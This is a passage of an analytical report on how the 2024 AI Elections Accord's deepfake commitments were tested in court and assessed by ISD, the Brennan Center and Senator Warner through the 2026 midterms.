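Critics thought the episode showed that voluntary rules were not enough. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Deepfake of Kamala Harris Reups Questions on Tech’s Self-Regulation* noted the irony of a platform's owner apparently breaking the platform's own policy. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such a video should be illegal.

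### The lawsuit over California's deepfake laws

On 17 September 2024, Newsom signed two bills on election deepfakes and announced that he had made the Harris video illegal in California. Kohls filed a lawsuit, *Kohls v. Bonta*, within minutes, according to his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. X, the video platform Rumble and the satirical website The Babylon Bee later brought their own challenges.

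One of the laws, AB 2839, applied to people who distributed deceptive election content, and let anyone who received it sue for damages. It allowed satire only with a disclaimer. The other, AB 2655, applied to platforms with at least a million users in California and would have reduced the discretion the accord left them. A platform had 36 hours to respond when a user reported a deepfake, and 72 hours from the report to remove or label content that met the law's definition. In the 120 days before an election, platforms had to remove fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral chances.

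Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked nearly all of AB 2839 on 2 October 2024 because it did not use the least restrictive means of protecting elections (*Kohls v. Bonta*, 2024). He struck down the entire law on 29 August 2025 (*Kohls v. Bonta*, 2025). He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in fair elections, but found that the law discriminated by viewpoint because it punished fakes that could hurt a candidate and ignored those that could help one. He also found it unconstitutionally vague.

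When the judge asked whether the Harris video counted as "materially deceptive", the state's lawyers would say only that one could argue it either way, according to X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026). Satirists could hardly be expected to know what was safe to post if the state's lawyers could not say whether the law covered a video that Governor Newsom had declared illegal.

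AB 2655 failed for a different reason. On 5 August 2025, Mendez ruled that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability as publishers of their users' posts. He reasoned that removing posts is something publishers do, and that labeling them is similar to editing. California argued that its law did not treat platforms as publishers because it left them no editorial choice. X Corp. answered that Section 230 forbids taking that choice away. It added that platforms would still have to distinguish deception from satire, and that they would remove too much because the law penalized only removing too little.

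The point about over-removal is good, but the judgments X called unreasonably difficult were close to those its own rule had required its staff to make in 2024. X's stronger argument was about who should make such judgments and how quickly.

California appealed the AB 2655 ruling on 19 September 2025, and X and the other challengers filed their answers on 11 March 2026. Unless the appeal succeeds, California cannot enforce the law against X or Rumble, and the state has agreed not to enforce it against other platforms that Section 230 protects. Neither ruling stops a platform from labeling or removing a deepfake under its own rules.

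## What outside checks found across the signatories

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, searched Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, X and TikTok for posts containing a dozen well-known AI-generated images and videos, including the slurred Harris speech. It chose fakes that others had already widely debunked. ISD published the results on 19 September 2024, nearly seven weeks before the US election.

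### A search for known fakes

Frances-Wright and Meyer, who wrote up the check for ISD, reported 154 posts that the platforms had failed to remove or properly label. These posts had 51 million impressions, excluding Facebook and Instagram, for which ISD could not get figures.

Two fakes seem to account for most of that total. One was a video that used a clone of Biden's voice to make him appear to swear after leaving the race. Unlabeled posts of it on X had more than 28 million views. The other was a set of images showing Taylor Swift and her fans supporting Trump, which drew 17.2 million views on X and TikTok. Swift later said the fakes had pushed her to endorse Harris publicly.

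ISD counted only copies that the platforms had neither labeled nor removed, so its figures do not show what share the platforms acted on. The 154 posts might be most of the copies or a small remainder, and a search of live posts cannot find those already taken down. The count also depends heavily on which fakes ISD chose. Musk's post of the mock Harris ad had more than 134 million views, over twice ISD's total for all 154 posts, so the count cannot have included it. ISD did count some media edited without AI, which the accord does not cover.

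The check is better evidence about detection. The fakes it covered should have been the easiest to catch, because journalists had already exposed them and a reverse image search found many of the copies. Yet on 4 September, users were still commenting as if they believed an AI-generated news article about Harris's running mate, Tim Walz, that had been debunked on 12 August. One X account had over 11 million views on its AI election content, apparently without any penalty.

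Commitment 4 applied only to content a company had detected, and ISD could not tell whether the platforms had detected these posts. Frances-Wright and Meyer thought that posts with so many views had probably been through several rounds of moderation, but they suspected that the platforms had no systematic way of detecting AI content. If so, the platforms mostly fell short on Commitment 3, the promise to look for fakes, and Commitment 4 did not apply. That seems the likelier explanation for most of the 154 posts.

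A doctored video on X showed Harris and Walz in front of a Revolutionary Communists of America sign. The original post had 400,000 views before users added a Community Note, and unlabeled screenshots kept circulating on X and Instagram afterwards. Since its users had already identified the fake, X could have looked for the copies.

### Platform rules before and after the accord

The platforms also had different rules for handling the fakes they found. In November 2023, three months before the accord, *Platforms’ Policies on AI-Manipulated and Generated Misinformation* (Miguel, 2023) compared the same five platforms for EU DisinfoLab. All five could label, downrank or remove at least some manipulated media, but for different reasons.

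The platforms had different rules for realistic AI videos posted without disclosure, such as one of a candidate silently taking a bribe. TikTok banned realistic AI scenes that the uploader had not disclosed. Facebook's rule for removing AI video covered only invented speech, so the bribe video would have stayed up, with a label and a lower ranking if a fact-checker rated it false. Instagram had no specific rule on AI outside political ads and relied on its general approach to false information. YouTube removed misleading manipulated content where it saw a serious risk of "egregious harm". X reserved removal for severe violations and could otherwise label a post or limit its reach.

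By mid-2024 the platforms' labeling policies had become more similar, though X had announced no changes. YouTube introduced a disclosure tool for creators in March, and TikTok announced in May that it would start automatically labeling AI content made with other companies' tools. Meta widened its labels that spring. The June 2024 update to Miguel's (2023) factsheet found that the platforms' definitions still differed but were "moving towards harmonisation".

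Meta and TikTok came to label AI content in similar ways, but their removal rules still differed. Meta stopped removing videos just because they were manipulated, while TikTok continued to ban some misleading AI content about public figures. The same fake could therefore stay up on Meta's platforms but be removed from TikTok.

The accord was probably only part of the reason for the shift to labels. In June 2023, the European Union asked signatories of its Code of Practice on Disinformation to label AI content. YouTube announced its disclosure rule that November, and Meta announced its first wider labels ten days before the signing in Munich. X, which had signed the accord but left the EU code, was the only one of the four companies that changed nothing. One company is weak evidence, but X's inaction suggests that signing the accord was not enough to change a platform's rules.

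Miguel also warned that labels should only supplement stronger measures. She criticized the platforms for relying largely on uploaders and AI companies to identify AI content. ISD's results, published that September, support her concerns. Four of the five platforms had expanded their labeling by then, but old fakes were still circulating without labels.

### How the Brennan Center rated the signatories

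The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) covered all 27 signatories and all eight commitments. It relied on the companies' own accounts, given in their replies to Senator Warner's May 2024 letter, the updates they submitted for the accord's website that September, and their answers to the Brennan Center's questions in December.

For each occasion, the researchers rated a company's account of each commitment as met, partly met or not met. They then kept the highest of the three ratings. They did not check whether the accounts were true, and they marked a commitment "not applicable" where a company's products made it irrelevant. Counting the final ratings for Commitment 4 in the Brennan Center's table gives this result:

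| Rating for Commitment 4 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Met (11) | Amazon, Anthropic, ElevenLabs, GitHub, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Snap, TikTok, X |
| Partly met (7) | Adobe, Gen, Inflection, Intuit, LG AI Research, LinkedIn, Stability AI |
| Not met (4) | IBM, NetApp, Nota, ZEFR |
| Not applicable (5) | Arm, McAfee, Trend Micro, TrueMedia, Truepic |

The ratings measure how well companies described their work. A company could be rated "not met" because it reported nothing on a commitment. NetApp and ZEFR submitted nothing, and IBM and Nota submitted reports that did not address Commitment 4, so these ratings do not show that any of the four mishandled a fake.

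Keeping the highest rating also let companies rely on early answers. Microsoft earned "met" with its reply to Warner, then reported nothing relevant to Commitment 4 on the other two occasions. ElevenLabs, Google and TikTok were the only companies to earn "met" for this commitment in December, the one round held after the US election. Google did so by referring to its September update.

The Brennan Center acknowledged these limits, labeling its top rating "commitment met per self-report." It blamed the accord, which set no agreed metrics and gave outsiders no way to audit the companies. Fewer than half the signatories sent an update for the accord's website, and only 12 answered the December request.

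### What earned a "met"

X's rating shows most clearly how little the method required. X replied only to Warner, and the Brennan Center's summary of that reply lists X's rules on manipulated media, election interference and impersonation, which were enough for a "met" rating. X sent the reply before Musk posted the mock Harris ad, and the researchers considered only what companies told them, so X's failure to label that video could not affect the rating. The accord is partly at fault because it counts publishing policies as a response.

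The Brennan Center rated LinkedIn only "partly met" because its measures were not specific to deceptive AI election content, although LinkedIn reported more than written rules. According to the AI Elections Accord's *Progress by company*, LinkedIn put a "Cr" icon on images and videos that carried Content Credentials. It also banned realistic media showing people saying or doing things they had not said or done, unless the poster clearly disclosed that the media was fake.

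That is a questionable reason, since a general ban on undisclosed fakes also covers fakes of candidates. The icon was a better reason to mark LinkedIn down, because users had to click it to learn whether AI was involved, and it could appear only if the data were still attached to the file.

The Brennan Center also applied its test unevenly. In April 2024, GitHub, a site where programmers share code, banned projects designed to produce disinformation or sexual images of people without their consent. The center rated this policy "partly met" in the first round because it did not specifically cover election content, then rated the same policy "met" in the second. GitHub had by then reported acting against some projects, which may explain the difference, but its policy was no more specific to elections than LinkedIn's.

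Snap earned "met" with a different approach. It told Warner that it did not try to detect AI content and applied the same rules to all content. Those rules banned harmful false information and false claims about voting procedures. Snap said it moderated content before it could spread widely, and that people reviewed every political ad and anything that reached a large audience.

The advantage of this approach is that moderators don't have to work out how a post was made before they act. A false voting date breaks Snap's rules whether someone types it, records it or clones a candidate's voice to announce it. The drawback is that viewers may get no warning about a convincing fake that breaks no other rule. Snap put visible watermarks on images from its own AI tools, but in May 2024 it was still considering whether to read the Content Credentials on files from elsewhere.

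The ratings for AI developers are the hardest to defend. OpenAI, Anthropic and ElevenLabs all earned "met" largely by describing what they forbade their customers to do:

- OpenAI banned the use of its tools for election deception and directed users with voting questions to reliable sources.
- Anthropic banned political campaigning and election interference with its models, and said it suspended accounts for serious violations.
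- ElevenLabs banned voter suppression and the impersonation of candidates. It said it blocked prohibited audio and could trace a clip back to the account that made it.

These rules may well prevent some fakes, and ElevenLabs' tracing could help investigators afterwards. But Commitment 4 covers only a company's own platform, and OpenAI could not label or remove a fake that someone had posted on Facebook. The Brennan Center rated Arm "not applicable", and that rating would have suited these three companies better. It would also have cut the number of signatories rated "met" from 11 to eight.

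A usage policy is also weak evidence of what a tool will refuse to do. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes newer Brennan Center tests that found significant flaws in AI companies' safeguards. Most of the chatbots tested could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had produced the content themselves. The tests took place in 2026, so they do not show how the same companies' tools behaved during the accord's term.

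### Warner's complaint about enforcement

Senator Mark Warner had noticed the gap between rules and enforcement months before the Brennan Center published its ratings. His *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (2024), released on 7 August, included replies from 20 companies. Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota had not answered. Warner thanked the companies for their "thoughtful engagement" and accepted that many had clear policies, but found "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing on enforcement".

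He was also disappointed that few companies gave users clear ways to report impersonation and get it dealt with. His most urgent concern before the election was that companies had no robust, standard way to share information about harmful AI content. A platform that identified a fake therefore could not reliably alert the others, which may help explain why ISD found the same fakes on several platforms.

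The companies had supplied some evidence of practical work. TikTok told Warner that it worked with 18 fact-checking organizations and gave selected groups special channels for reporting content. Microsoft described a portal where candidates and election authorities could report deceptive AI content about themselves. Snap explained which posts got human review. The companies were describing how their systems should work, but Warner was asking how well they enforced their rules and what resources they devoted to enforcement.

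TikTok offered one of the few enforcement figures. In December 2024, it told the Brennan Center that it had found over 97% of the videos it removed in the third quarter under its "Integrity & Authenticity" policies before anyone reported them. Those policies go well beyond AI, and the figure doesn't count the fakes TikTok missed.

The Brennan Center wanted any future accord to specify what companies must report and to let outsiders verify it. It proposed that signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits, overseen by experts from universities and civil society. It also called for laws on transparency and enforcement, because companies working under a voluntary accord set their own standards for compliance. Just Security pointed to the Santa Clara Principles as an existing model. Under these principles, social media companies should publish how often they enforce their policies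 and how accurate their automated decisions are.

### New requests before the 2026 midterms

Senator Mark Warner tried again after the accord's term had ended, sending a letter to 17 companies on 16 March 2026. *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026) gives the text. The recipients included signatories such as Meta, Google and OpenAI, and companies that had never signed, such as Reddit, Pinterest and Bluesky. Warner wrote to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but did not list X separately.

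In the letter, Warner (2026) described voluntary efforts such as the accord as "imperfect and no substitute for comprehensive federal legislation", though he counted them among the few meaningful defenses available before the midterms. His requests to platforms were more detailed than Commitment 4. He asked them to:

- set and enforce clear rules on AI-generated and manipulated media, and consider requiring visible markers
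- check uploads for Content Credentials and watermarks, and use other detection tools on files without them
- look for impersonation campaigns and promptly contact the victims
- share information with other platforms about harmful fakes
- keep a public database of manipulated media that broke their rules, especially election content.

The database would be the most useful of these for judging a platform's response. ISD could find fakes that platforms had left up, but it could not see which ones they had detected. A public record of detected fakes would provide much of that missing information, particularly if it included dates and the action taken, but Warner did not ask for those details. He also set no deadline for responding to a fake.

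The open letter from Verified Voting and others, published on 17 June 2026, asked companies for more of the missing numbers in transparency reports before and after the November elections. Each company would report how many election-related problems it had found and what it did about them, broken down by the rule involved, the language of the content and whether a user report or an automatic system had flagged it. A breakdown by language could have exposed gaps like the one in Meta's Kurdish-language fact-checking.

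The organizations also wanted platforms to label content as AI-generated, AI-modified or human-created, and to quickly and consistently remove content that broke their rules. They asked for extra precautions from 90 days before the general election until officials certified the results. They urged companies to recommit to the accord for future elections and to report publicly on how they carried it out.

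Warner published the companies' replies in 2024, but no comparable set of replies to either 2026 letter appears to be public. By October, senior Democrats were complaining that companies had gone backwards, and they wanted stronger safeguards against false voting information, foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*).

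On 21 October, 13 days before the midterms, Warner told reporters he had sent a "fairly testy letter" to 25 technology companies. He accused them of breaking a promise to take down or clearly label AI election fakes and said they had "hugely failed at this" (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*). Warner was running for reelection, and his description of the promise was stricter than Commitment 4.
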